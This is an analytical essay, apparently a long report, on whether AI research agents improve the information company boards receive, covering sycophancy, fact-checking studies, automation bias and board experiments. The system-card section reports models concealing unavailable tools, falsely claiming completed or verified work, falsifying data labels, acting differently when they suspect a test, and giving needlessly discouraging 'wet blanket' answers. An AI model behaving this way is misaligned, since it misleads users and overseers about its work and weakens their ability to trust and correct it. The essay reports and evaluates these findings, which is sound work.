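An agent should sometimes move towards the user's view, because the user may know something the agent doesn't. *A Rational Analysis* mentions earlier work that defines sycophancy as moving further than the evidence justifies. Bayes' rule defines the justified amount precisely.

Suppose the agent's research puts the probability that the acquisition will pay off at 40%. The finance director thinks that it will, and she judges such deals correctly 70% of the time, whether they turn out well or badly. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the strength of her evidence:

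$$\frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 1.56$$

Odds of 1.56 to 1 equal a probability of about 61%, so an agent that reasoned properly would move from 40% to 61%. Moving to 90% would be sycophantic. But if the finance director is sponsoring the deal and would recommend it either way, her opinion contains no information, so the second fraction becomes 1 and the probability should stay at 40%.

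The agent usually can't tell which of these finance directors is using it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) avoids this problem in some of its test questions by telling the model how often a source is right. Real users seldom supply that information, and executives sponsoring a deal are unlikely to volunteer that they would have recommended it anyway.

### What developers report about candour

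Candour about the agent's own work is separate from balance. In the Polish example, the agent should have told the board that the court register did not load. Developers now test for such failures and publish the results in system cards, which describe their safety tests of a new model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes two relevant tests. In the first, OpenAI gave the model tasks that would normally require a search, made the search tool unavailable and counted how often the model's final message did not disclose that the tool was unavailable. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra. The second test looked for misleading statements about coding work, such as false reports that the model had completed a step, verified a result or was still working in the background. Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra.

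These are large improvements, but a board can't work out from a ratio how often to expect the problem. A tenfold improvement could be a fall from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. Knowing the underlying rates wouldn't be enough either, because OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standing instructions that discourage deception in its own products.

OpenAI also simulated how the models would have handled 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitoring software flagged lower-severity misbehaviour in 13.6% of tasks for Astra, or about one in seven, and 19.5% for Sol. OpenAI's examples of such misbehaviour include overstating confidence and overclaiming success, but the flags also cover other behaviour. Categories associated with deception and concealed uncertainty were among those that declined. These rates may not carry over to board research,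 since the tasks all involved coding.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had three days of access to a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. When testers asked follow-up questions, the model sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld a correction.

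Apollo does not regard the low rate as substantial evidence that Astra is well behaved. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's notes mentioned that it might be in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. The same problem affects Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), these models voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

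Anthropic reports similar results to OpenAI's, with some qualifications. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, describes the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the model would be even-handed about an acquisition. For the smaller Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" but qualified this by mentioning "wet blanket" responses, presumably meaning needlessly discouraging ones. A model that finds fault with every proposal is as unbalanced as one that praises them all, and directors would soon learn to ignore it.

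Omissions are harder to test than false statements because the tester has to decide what the model should have included. *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (dave.engineer, 2025) notes that Anthropic's tests found Opus 4.5 lying by omission. *Section 4a*, another part of the independent summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports "dramatic reductions in important omissions" by the time of that model in 2026. But a model can also leave something out because it misjudges its importance. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 is strong at reviewing literature but poorly calibrated about which details matter. An agent with that weakness could read about the clinic chain's warehouse and leave it out without intending to deceive.

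Developers ran almost all of these tests on products they sell, and even Apollo's results appear in OpenAI's document. Some of the developers' staff are less reassured about future models. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) reports that one researcher told Axios that models smarter than people will "be able to trick us successfully".

### Can a board ask for the opposing case?

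A defender of agents could reply that one-sidedness is easy to fix because the board can also ask for the case against the acquisition. An executive might hesitate to argue against a deal the chief executive wants, but an agent has no job to lose. The bottled-water answers support part of this reply, since OpenAI's agent argued for whichever side the question requested. Doing the same for an acquisition would take perhaps half an hour and cost very little.

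An agent has no job to lose, but it can still defer to the user, as models did when they abandoned correct answers in the sycophancy experiments. In *Tracing mechanisms*, all three small models were more sycophantic when the user expressed an opinion over several rounds rather than once. If larger models behave the same way, an executive who has spent an hour refining the case for a deal would get a weaker opposing case in that conversation than in a new one.

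An opposing case is also hard to evaluate. If an agent will argue either side on request, the fact that it has produced a case against the deal is not evidence that the deal is bad. Some agents also tend to give an answer when they should report that they found none, as their responses to DeepHalluBench's unanswerable questions suggest. Those questions were not requests for opposing arguments, but an agent asked for the weaknesses of a sound deal may well produce some anyway. An opposing case is therefore useful more for specific facts that the directors did not know and can check, such as the warehouse, than for its overall persuasiveness.

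An agent can find such a fact only if it appears in a source the agent can reach. If only the distributor's sales manager knows about the warehouse, the agent will not find out about it with either request. Whether agents can usefully challenge management therefore depends partly on how much of the bad news is in public sources. None of these experiments tested whether directors who read both cases make better decisions than directors who read one.

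## Can people or other AI systems catch the errors?

People and AI checkers each catch some of the errors in an agent's report, and they do better together. Even specialists miss many errors when they work alone. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked doctoral students to check claims in AI-written reports on subjects the students had published on. The students gave the right verdict on only 60.8% of a hidden set of test claims.

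### How specialists did on their own

The specialists had several advantages. They wrote the research questions themselves, chose the three reports they felt most confident checking, and knew they would get full pay only if they passed hidden tests. The reports came from OpenAI's agent (running on o3), Google's agent (on Gemini 2.5 Pro) and an open-source agent.

Huang and colleagues took about 40 claims from each report, favouring those that mattered most to the argument and those that software flagged as doubtful. They hid 143 claims with known answers among them, of which 23 were genuine and 120 were real sentences in which the team had planted an error. One planted error swapped the findings of two studies, and another changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300.

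The specialists judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly, or 60.8%. Because 120 of the claims contained planted errors, most of the specialists' mistakes were missed errors. A checker who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%. If the specialists accepted all 23 genuine claims, they caught 64 of the planted errors, or 53%. If they rejected every genuine claim, which is very unlikely, they caught 87, or 73%.

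A board might do better, because a claim about the Polish market is probably easier to check than one about soil bacteria. But directors are rarely specialists in a report's subject. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that people who knew one branch of language-model research became slower and less accurate when they checked a report on a neighbouring branch. Their attention also faded over long sessions.

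### What happened when an agent challenged them

Huang and colleagues then let AI agents dispute the specialists' verdicts, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score.

1. A specialist judges each claim alone, and the verdict goes on record.
2. An agent checks the same claims.
3. Where the agent disagrees with the record, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
4. The specialist compares the two sets of reasons and changes the record if the agent's are stronger.
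5. The researchers score the agent against the revised record, and a stronger agent starts the next round.

| Round | Agent | Test claims judged correctly | Claims needing the specialists' work | Share of specialists' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents (GPT-4.1) | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

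The specialists' accuracy rose by almost 20 points in the first round, even though the first agent was far from perfect. The agent alone judged 104 of the 143 test claims correctly and the specialists alone judged 87 correctly, but together they reached 115. The specialists accepted the agent's correction in 32 of the 40 cases where only the agent was right, and gave way to it in only four of the 23 where only the specialist was right. These counts are calculated from the published percentages.

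The agent and the specialist both made the other 16 errors, and the procedure corrected none of them. It raises a dispute only when the two disagree, so nobody reopens a mistake they share. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have shared about 15 (143 × 0.39 × 0.27). Their mistakes therefore seem to have been largely unrelated, which is probably why combining the two worked so well.

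No comparison group rechecked the claims without an agent, so part of the improvement may come from a second look. The sample was also small, since the main test used 15 reports, three per specialist, and so involved about five people.

### Automation bias

The specialists resisted the agent's wrong advice fairly well, but people in other experiments have done much worse. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs, leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the machine did not flag.

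The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the study measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI, not how any real product performs. A director who has read ten good reports from an agent is in a similar position to the radiologists after their first ten mammograms.

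Another medical review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them about ten times as likely to decide accurately. Wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI, so the net effect depends on how often the advice is wrong.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants who had no knowledge of the task and little reason to care about it. The other four all tested experts on tasks from their own work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point were less likely than the general public to follow wrong AI advice on an identification task.

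*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in ordinary medical practice, offers some reassurance. It compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. Software could barely distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the doctors with the chatbot had not simply adopted its text. The comparison does not show whether they would have noticed a mistake in that text.

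Automation bias therefore seems real, but its size depends heavily on the circumstances. None of these experiments tested directors. Like the experts, directors have a strong interest in getting a decision right, but they often lack the expertise to spot a wrong figure.

The doctoral students may have differed from the radiologists partly because they recorded their own verdicts before they saw the agent's. They also knew that the agent could be wrong. According to the research summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), asking people to decide before they see an AI recommendation reduces over-reliance. Explanations are less dependable because they can increase over-reliance, though they help when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. A board usually gets the agent's conclusion first, in a paper whose claims take a long time to check.

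People can also ignore correct advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) mentions a 2026 trial in which AI did improve physicians' diagnoses, but physicians using AI still did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Adding a human reviewer to an AI does not guarantee a better result than either would achieve alone.

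Review is weaker still when the reviewer and the machine share a bias, as may happen with forecasts. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models predicting share returns put too much weight on recent trends, were too optimistic and gave ranges that were too narrow. Executives have also given ranges that were too narrow. The paper's 2024 version, which tested GPT-4, an older model, cites a survey of finance chiefs whose ranges should have contained the market's return 80% of the time. They contained it 36% of the time, a worse result than GPT-4's. A finance director might approve a model's overconfident forecast because it matches their own.

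### Do citations make readers check?

Citations let people check an AI system's answers, but people seem to do so rarely. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports that people used their mouse to inspect the citations in a chatbot's answers in only 9.77% of cases. They trusted answers less when they checked the citations, though doubt may have prompted the checking. Some of the citations were random, and when people checked these, they trusted the answer no more than one with no citations.

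*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in the answers they reached with an AI system's help. Verifying the sources helped people judge when they could rely on the system, but some over-reliance remained.

So most readers probably take citations as reassurance. A paper with 60 footnotes might even get less scrutiny than one with none, though neither experiment tested this. Both experiments also involved chatbot answers, whereas a board pack takes much longer to read and its readers have less time for each footnote.

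### Can software repair bad links?

Dead and invented links are the easiest errors for software to catch. Rao and colleagues built a tool that labels each web address as live, dead, probably invented or unknown, using much the same check as in their main study. They let three models from 2025 use the tool to check and replace their own links while answering 435 questions.

| Model | Failed links without the tool | Failed links with the tool | Links the tool could not classify |
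|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

Rao and colleagues report that the tool brought failed links below 1%, but that figure excludes the links in the last column, which could not be classified, often because of paywalls or blocks on automated visitors. When they opened 600 of these links in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, the true share of failed links would be about 1% for Gemini and 3% for GPT-5.1 and Claude. That is still a large improvement for Gemini and GPT-5.1, and a smaller one for Claude.

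A model also has to act on the tool's findings. The smaller GPT-5 Nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses it had already rejected, sometimes through 14 rounds of correction. About 7.5% of the model's final links were not live.

The experiment did not measure whether the replacement pages supported the claims. A model might replace a dead link with the intended page or with any working page on the same subject. In the PwC test, nearly all the links already opened and the main problem was pages that did not support the claims, so fixing dead links would have improved those reports very little.

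Tools that compare citations with claims are less accurate. Rao and colleagues mention one, CiteGuard, that attributes citations correctly 68% of the time, compared with 70% for people. Another, CiteAudit, verifies references with 97% accuracy on artificial examples but 90% on real ones. A board should therefore expect such a tool to perform worse in practice than in its developer's own tests.

### Can an agent check the claims themselves?

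DeepFact-Eval, the agent from the later rounds of the doctoral students' test, checks more than the cited page. It reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and summarises them. It then returns to each document with detailed questions, in case the summary left out something important, and searches again if it still doesn't have enough evidence.

DeepFact-Eval judged 83.4% of 621 claims correctly with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. A general research agent used as a checker judged 69.1% correctly. The best of four older fact-checking programs, which rely on short extracts from search results, reached 58.5%. A program that approved every claim would score about the same, because roughly 59% of the claims were supported.

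The scores probably overstate DeepFact-Eval's accuracy. The specialists had revised the answer key in two rounds after reading DeepFact-Eval's arguments, so the key partly reflects them. Huang and colleagues also tested it on other collections of claims, including SciFact, where they revised its estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. They had re-examined only the cases where it disagreed with the official answer, so the revision could only raise the score.

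An overall accuracy of 83.4% also combines two kinds of mistake. Based on the published figures, DeepFact-Eval appears to have caught a little over three-quarters of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 12% of the sound ones. If an agent's report contained 100 claims, 20 of them unsupported, a checker with these rates would flag about 24 claims, 15 of them correctly, and pass about five unsupported ones. The 76 claims it passed would be much more reliable than the original 100, but a director could not treat them as verified.

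A second model can also review the first one's verdicts. Huang and colleagues tried this with three agents, and in every pairing the review produced better verdicts than the first agent had. A weak agent reviewing a strong one did about as well as the reverse. To them, this suggests that the evidence the agents had found limited the results more than their skill in judging it did. A reviewer that only rereads the first agent's evidence will therefore probably add less than one that does its own search.

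What a reviewer is told beforehand can also affect its judgment. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict, even when the judge could inspect the evidence. An executive would naturally ask for a check by saying something like "Finance has confirmed these figures, please double-check." If that assurance influences the reviewer as the claims in the experiment did, it could make the check less useful.

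### Why two models may make the same mistake

A second checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, but language models often make the same ones. They learn from much of the same text, and some share a developer or a parent model. When they search the web, they may also find the same inaccurate page.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to voting, because a user doesn't know in advance which model will be best. Still, majority voting was a poor way to pick out the right answer from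 the models' responses.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to agree more when they were wrong. Two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Two models from different companies, with no known connection, did so on 99.9%, so buying the checker from another vendor does not guarantee independence. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all of them got wrong. On one of those, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine.

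A short calculation shows how much this weakens a second check. Let $e$ be the share of claims the first model gets wrong, $q$ the chance that the second model is also wrong about such a claim, and $s$ the chance that both then give the same wrong answer. The share of claims on which the models agree and are both wrong is

$$u = e \times q \times s$$

Suppose that each model is wrong 10% of the time and that every question has three wrong answers. If the models err independently, the chance that both give the same wrong answer is $u = 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.33$, or about 0.3%. Now suppose instead that the second model is wrong on half of the first model's mistakes, and that $s$, the chance that their answers match when both are wrong, is 0.87, as in the Colombian test. Then $u$ is about 4.4%. In that case, agreement between the models would lower the chance that an answer is wrong from 10%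 to about 5%, compared with about 0.4% if the models were independent.

These tests used exam questions, so they measure shared knowledge more than shared sources. Research agents can fill some gaps in their training by searching, but this can also lead both agents to the same false page, as it could in the earlier experiment with misleading documents.

The doctoral students were worse checkers than the agent, but their mistakes were mostly unrelated to the agent's, so they added more than their accuracy alone would suggest. A sales manager who knows Polish vets might similarly be a useful second checker, even if a model would judge most of the claims more accurately.

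### What checking costs

Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 hours of expert work to check 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes per claim across all rounds. If the first round took 65.5% of that time, as it did in the main test, an unassisted check took about 17 minutes per claim. Some claims took hours. Business claims may be quicker to check, so 17 minutes is only a rough guide.

Checking a report with $n$ claims takes $nm/60$ hours if each claim takes $m$ minutes. The table also uses the average number of links that the OpenAI and Gemini agents cited per report in 2025, with an assumed three minutes to open each page and compare it with the text.

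| What someone checks | Number | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every link in a report from OpenAI's agent | 41 | 3 (assumed) | 2.1 |
| Every link in a report from Gemini's agent | 113 | 3 (assumed) | 5.7 |
| Every claim in a 100-claim report | 100 | 17 | 28 |
| Only the claims that DeepFact-Eval flags in that report | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| The five claims behind a recommendation | 5 | 17 | 1.4 |

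Whether checking takes longer than the agent saves depends on how long the research would have taken without the agent, which none of these studies measured for board papers. If an analyst would have needed 16 hours, which is also an assumption, fully checking about 56 claims (16 × 60 / 17) would use up the time saved. Checking all 100 would take 12 hours more than the agent saved. But an analyst's own report would also need some checking, so only the extra checking that the agent's report requires should be counted against the time saved.

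The assumed 16 hours may be generous. In the 2024 physician trial, doctors with GPT-4 took 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for doctors without it, a difference that could be due to chance. *AI Consilium* describes a 2025 trial in which GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about patient care but made them slower. Some estimates of the time offices lose to reworking AI output are larger, but one prominent survey relied on workers' own guesses, as The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* points out.

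Machine checking is cheaper than human checking. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 cost $1.16 per claim at December 2025 prices, or $116 for 100 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowered the cost of 100 claims to $21, but accuracy fell from 83.4% to 76.3%. Most of the cost of using such a checker is therefore the seven hours a person needs to investigate the claims it flags.

That person can skip some of the flags with a modest loss of accuracy. When Huang and colleagues simulated reviewing half of the disagreements in each round, accuracy after three rounds was 85.3%, compared with 90.9% for reviewing them all. Reviewing a quarter gave 76.2%.

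Effort also affects whether people correct the errors they see. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data, and they corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. If a company asks an executive to verify 100 claims the evening before the board papers are due, the executive will probably sign off without doing the 28 hours of checking required.

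Checking just the five claims behind the Polish recommendation would take about an hour and a half, which is realistic for most major decisions. It would probably catch the wrong market size, but not the omission of the wholesaler's exclusive contract.

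## Do agents improve on what boards were told before?

AI research agents can probably improve a board's information when the missing facts are public or buried in the company's own papers. They help much less when management withholds the facts. Most of the direct evidence comes from anecdotes and simulations, but the information boards received before was not very good.

### What Star's executives did not tell the board

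Suncity was the biggest junket (a business that brings wealthy gamblers to casinos) at Star Entertainment, the casino company in the 2026 Australian case. Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, alleged in *26-040MR Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026) that Star's turnover from Suncity reached about A$5.9 billion in the 2019 financial year. Star gave Suncity an exclusive gaming room called Salon 95.

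Gregory Hawkins, who oversaw the Sydney casino, knew how Suncity's representatives behaved in that room. Lee (2026), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*, records that Hawkins did not tell the board this at its meetings on 26 July 2018 or 15 August 2019. Senior executives also failed to tell directors that law-enforcement agencies were interested in Suncity, according to the Crown Solicitor's Office in New South Wales.

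The board also did not hear about a problem with Star's bank. ASIC says that between 2013 and 2019 Star's customers used China UnionPay cards to obtain over A$900 million from the bank's cash machines, although UnionPay did not allow people to use its cards for gambling. When UnionPay and the bank asked Star to confirm that the cards were not funding gambling, Star sent an email that Lee calls "badly misleading". Paula Martin, Star's chief lawyer, approved the email and did not tell the board.

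The court ordered the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, to pay A$700,000 and Martin to pay A$400,000. It also disqualified them from managing companies for six and seven years, according to ASIC's *26-123MR Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026). *Section 180 in action*, by the law firm Mallesons, reports that both are appealing.

Some of the facts reached directors, in appendices or in understated form. Clayton Utz notes that on at least one occasion, important papers arrived only moments before the day's meetings began. But the directors also asked few questions. The minutes show one of them pressing management on how Star assessed credit, and little other sustained scrutiny. AICD's *Star Entertainment Group* quotes Lee's conclusion that governance failures "seldom arise because information is entirely absent".

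The non-executives did not testify, so the court had to rely mainly on documents. These directors may have heard or asked more than the minutes show, so the table is only a rough guide to what an agent could have contributed.

| What the board needed to know | Where the information was | Could an agent have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| The press had linked Suncity to organised crime | Newspapers | Yes, with a web search |
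| The board pack contained warnings | Appendices and softened summaries | Probably, if it had the whole pack |
| Whether Star had fixed the faults that KPMG found in its money-laundering controls | Internal records | No, but it could have suggested asking for proof |
| How Suncity's representatives behaved in Salon 95 | Known to casino executives | No |
| Star had misled its bank | Company email | No |

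The first row is the easiest, but an agent might have added little there. On 8 August 2019, a week before the second of those board meetings, The Age newspaper reported Bekier as saying that Star would keep working with Suncity despite its alleged links to organised crime. A director who read the newspaper could have found the article as well as an agent could.

The table also relies on hindsight, since somebody would have had to ask the agent about Suncity. If asked for "risks facing casinos", the agent might have listed money laundering as one of twenty items.

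### How reliable are ordinary board papers?

Star is an extreme case, so it cannot show how often management's papers mislead a board. Broader evidence about boards tends to come from companies that sell to them. The Global Recruiter's *AI puts Board decision-making under pressure* (2026) reports a Board Intelligence survey in which 86% of directors said that overly rigid or inconsistent decision-making frameworks had contributed to delayed, rushed or poor decisions in the previous six months. Board Intelligence sells software and advice marketed as a fix for such problems. The question also concerned how boards decide, and a board can have a poor process even when its papers are accurate.

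Evidence from other kinds of work suggests that people are a fallible standard for judging agents, as the finance chiefs' overconfident forecasts showed. Expert reviewers can also disagree about the same document. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). A second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

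None of these figures is an error rate for board papers. To measure one, researchers could give the same 50 business questions to management teams and agents, then have graders apply the same tests to every paper without knowing who wrote it. The citation benchmarks described earlier graded only AI systems, so a low score does not show that the board's usual paper would have been better.

### What could an agent add?

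The first argument for agents is that they can search outside the company, so directors no longer have to rely only on what management supplies. An agent can also read the whole board pack, including the appendices that a director would skip, and compare it with earlier packs and public filings. If the sales director put the Polish market at €8 million last year and €40 million this year, an agent could point out the jump. An agent can also argue against a proposal when nobody at the meeting wants to.

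Birchall reported several examples in Fortune in November 2026. One chief executive has AI play an activist investor, a shareholder who campaigns for changes at the company. At a company that makes many acquisitions, a director asks AI to argue against every deal. An executive at IQ-EQ says a director she has known for years now asks questions they would never have asked before. She also says some boards have reportedly used AI to break a deadlock.

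These are anecdotes, told mostly by people who sell software or services to boards, and none includes what happened afterwards. It is also unclear whether any of them involved a research agent rather than an ordinary chatbot. Birchall also quotes the head of the board practice at Odgers, who fears that AI could become a new source of groupthink if directors rely too heavily on a tool that few of them understand.

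Shekshnia and Yakubovich give more detailed examples in Board Agenda, though these are anecdotes too. An Austrian chair asked a language model to simulate scenarios for a proposed acquisition, which helped the board decide that the deal was too risky. Management has since routinely included scenario analysis in its proposals. A Dutch chair had Claude 3.7 Sonnet re-examine four of her board's conclusions. It confirmed three, and the board then debated the fourth in more depth. A chair in Finland asked ChatGPT to review the results of a two-day strategy retreat, and its recommendations matched the board's own.

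The Finnish board perhaps shouldn't have become more confident when ChatGPT agreed with it. If ChatGPT saw only the board's conclusions and the reasons for them, its agreement added very little evidence, especially since some models readily agree with their users. The Austrian example is more persuasive because using AI changed what management gave the board, although nobody knows how the rejected acquisition would have turned out. Shekshnia and Yakubovich themselves warn that AI often avoids contentious debates, which is a serious weakness if it is meant to challenge the board.

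### Would management tell the board less?

An independent source is less valuable if management uses AI too and then shares less with the board. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this could happen.

In the model, a chief executive finds a deal of difficulty $x$ and has knowledge $z$. Both are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and nobody can observe either. She assesses the deal correctly if $x \le z$, which happens half the time. She can ask the board for help, but asking suggests that she lacks ability and makes the board more likely to replace her.

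Now suppose she has an AI system that can solve a share $\kappa$ of the problems she cannot. The share of deals that neither of them can assess correctly is

$$\frac{1}{2}(1-\kappa)$$

With $\kappa = 0.6$, this falls from 50% to 20%. The chief executive has less reason to consult the board, so the board learns less about her deals and her ability. To get her to share information again, shareholders choose a friendlier board that monitors her less. She becomes harder to dismiss and earns less. When the AI substitutes for the board's advice in this way, the company loses value and she is no better off.

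Giving the board its own AI offsets some of this effect, but reverses it only if AI improves directors' abilities significantly more than the chief executive's. That seems unlikely in most companies, since executives, unlike non-executive directors, work with the company's data every day.

The model is theoretical, with no data from real boards, and it may exaggerate the problem because many companies require the chief executive to bring large deals to the board whether or not she wants its advice. The Austrian example also suggests the opposite effect, since management supplied more analysis after the board had used AI. Still, a test of an agent's accuracy would not show whether management had started telling the board less.

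AI may also make weak papers harder to recognise. Ferreira and Li cite a study in which generative AI reduced the accuracy of applicant screening by 4% to 9%, because less-qualified people used it to write like experts. A director who used to spot a poorly researched paper by its clumsy writing may lose that clue.

### What happened when an AI board met human ones?

Shekshnia and Yakubovich also led an experiment, described in Stern's *Aye, robot* (2026), that comes closer to a controlled test. Six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots received the same agenda and debated the same business issue in a two-hour meeting. The human boards assessed themselves afterwards. Independent experts and AI assessors also judged all seven boards on eight criteria: decision quality, practicality of the decisions, collective learning, participation, use of facts, fairness of the process,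 depth of exploration and the chair's performance.

According to INSEAD's summary of *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, the AI board was significantly ahead of the human boards on decision quality, use of evidence, inclusivity and planning for implementation, but it lacked empathy and did little to build trust. Assessors found that the human boards showed "limited engagement with the pre-read" and kept discussing the options without settling on a strategy. The AI directors cited figures from the board papers and reconciled discrepancies between them.

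This is reasonable evidence that AI can read the papers and keep a discussion on track, which human boards often fail to do. It is much weaker evidence that AI makes better decisions. The researchers compared one AI board with the human ones on one case, and nobody could find out whether its decision would have worked. Several headings measure how the meeting was run, so a board could score well on participation, fairness and chairing while approving a bad acquisition. The AI assessors may have favoured an AI style of argument, although the human experts reached similar verdicts on decision quality. The executives also had less reason to prepare for a simulation than for a meeting of their own board.

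More importantly, the boards all worked from the same materials, and nobody played the part of Hawkins, who knew something important and did not mention it. The experiment therefore tested how well boards use the information they have, which was only part of the problem at Star. INSEAD's summary ends with the claim that companies that integrate AI into governance will outpace those that don't, which goes well beyond the results.

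An earlier simulation did measure business results. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) reports that AI running a virtual car company beat human players on market share and profitability but faltered when events were unpredictable. The AI was GPT-4o, now an old model, and it was compared with the best two students and the best two managers, according to heise online's *AI as boss*. Four people make a very small comparison group, though choosing the best players made it harder for the AI to win. Its difficulty with unpredictable events matters for boards because directors can rely least on last year's board papers in a sudden crisis.

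Larger experiments have tested individuals. Ferreira and Li cite a randomised trial of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, in which those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of over 40% higher quality. They also cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in which people with access to an AI answer largely stopped saying "I don't know". Their answers were correct less often, but they became much more confident. A director using AI might therefore arrive better prepared but be less willing to admit that a proposal makes no sense to them.

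### Does OnBoard's 32-point gap show that AI rules work?

OnBoard's *Most boards have no AI policy*, which is paid content in Fortune, advertises a 32-point "effectiveness gap" between boards that govern their directors' use of AI and boards that don't. OnBoard sorted the boards in its 2026 survey into five stages, from no rules to an enforced policy. At the enforced end, 88% rated themselves effective, compared with 55% of those with nothing in place. (That makes 33 points, so the headline presumably reflects rounding.)

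The comparison is between boards with different rules, not between boards that use AI and boards that don't, so it doesn't show whether AI improves a board's information. The boards also rated their own effectiveness, and some respondents may have written the policies. Only 6% of boards, about 32 of the 531 respondents, had an enforced policy, so the 88% represents roughly 28 people.

Even if the gap is real, the policy may not have caused it. A well-run board is probably more likely to enforce an AI policy and also more likely to be effective for other reasons. Suppose that the policy has no effect, and that 90% of well-run boards and 50% of other boards rate themselves effective. Suppose also that 95% of the boards with an enforced policy are well run, compared with 12.5% of the boards with nothing. The shares that rate themselves effective are then

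$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.50 = 0.88$$

$$0.125 \times 0.90 + 0.875 \times 0.50 = 0.55$$

These figures match OnBoard's, even though the policy in this example has no effect. The assumed proportions are fairly extreme, so some of the gap may still come from the policies, but the survey can't separate the two explanations. Following the same boards before and after they adopted a policy would give better evidence, and assigning policies at random would be better still.

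OnBoard is also inconsistent about when the improvement occurs. It reports the largest gain in effectiveness when a board first writes its rules down, but then states that the gains come when the rules are enforced, not when they are written. The second statement may refer only to confidence in security.

### How did agents handle questions with no published answer?

Some of a board's hardest questions have no answer on the web, such as whether the Polish distributor would still be worth buying if its largest customer left. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended AI research questions whose answers the agents also could not look up. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect a change in the kind of data a model receives.

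For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate credits for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

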